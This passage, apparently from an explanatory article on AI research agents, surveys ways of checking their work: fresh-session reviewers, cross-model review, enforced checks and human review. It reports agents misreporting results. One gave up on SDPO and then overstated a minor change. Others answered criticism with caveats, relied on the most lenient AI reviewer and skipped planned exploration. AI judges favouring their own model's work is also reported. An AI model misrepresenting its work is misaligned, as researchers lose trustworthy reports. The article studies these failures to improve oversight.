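- Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main contribution, though that change added little to its score.

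The human researchers had already shown that SDPO works, so Fable 5.1's negative results may well have come from a fault in its own code or settings. If so, the agent mistook its own error for evidence against the method. The study covers only one human invention, so it is more useful for understanding how agents can mislead than for estimating how often they do.

### A fresh reviewer or a different model

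The simplest remedy for the blind spot is to start a new session and have the model review the experiment as if someone else had done it. *Cross-Context Review* recommends this, but it assumes, without directly measuring, that the new session removes the blind spot.

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a reviewer of this kind, which saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. It helped most when it asked for an experiment and the agent ran it. In the personality study, the reviewer first scored the paper 3 out of 10, and the agent responded with stronger tests. One test compared the paper's method with a competing method that had the same training budget, and it overturned the paper's main claim. More often, the agents responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

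Starting a fresh session removes the old context, but the model keeps any misunderstanding it learned in training. A different model should share fewer of the same errors, though perhaps not many fewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often if they were both accurate, came from the same developer, or had the same basic design. The errors of the two strongest models may therefore overlap more than a laboratory expects, although pooling several models did find more planted errors in Litvak's test.

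An AI judge may also favour work by its own model. In *MLR-Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded the ten experiments that Claude Code had run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude gave much higher marks. But Claude may simply give higher marks to any work. To find out, Chen and colleagues would have needed both judges to grade experiments run with Gemini too.

The agent also shouldn't choose which reviewer to believe. Kirgis and colleagues gave their two agents three outside AI review tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

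### Required checks and human review

Instructions alone don't make an agent carry out its checks. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agent in the personality study planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Each agent could also use one paid review from the strongest outside tool, but only one agent did. But the instruction to double-check subagents' results worked well, perhaps because the main agent could compare each claim with a record.

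Software could enforce the important checks by rejecting any report that lacks them. In the email experiment, it could require a printout of ten subject lines as the new component receives them. The printout would reveal the blanks because it would use real emails, not ones the agent invented. The software could also attach a list of every training run to the report and retrain the final method with new seeds, which would expose gains that came from reruns, like those in Epoch AI's test. These suggestions follow from the failures above, but neither study compared agents with and without enforced checks.

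Human review has the best record in these studies, but it takes a lot of time. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each of the agents' results, which Owen and Bye say undercuts the value of using AI for research. The expert reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues took so much effort that the team could include only two papers.

People might save time by reviewing a project early. Both agents in that study gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. In a progress report, Africa wrote that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A researcher could have questioned the small, hand-picked tests behind those decisions while the agent still had more than 100 hours to run better ones.
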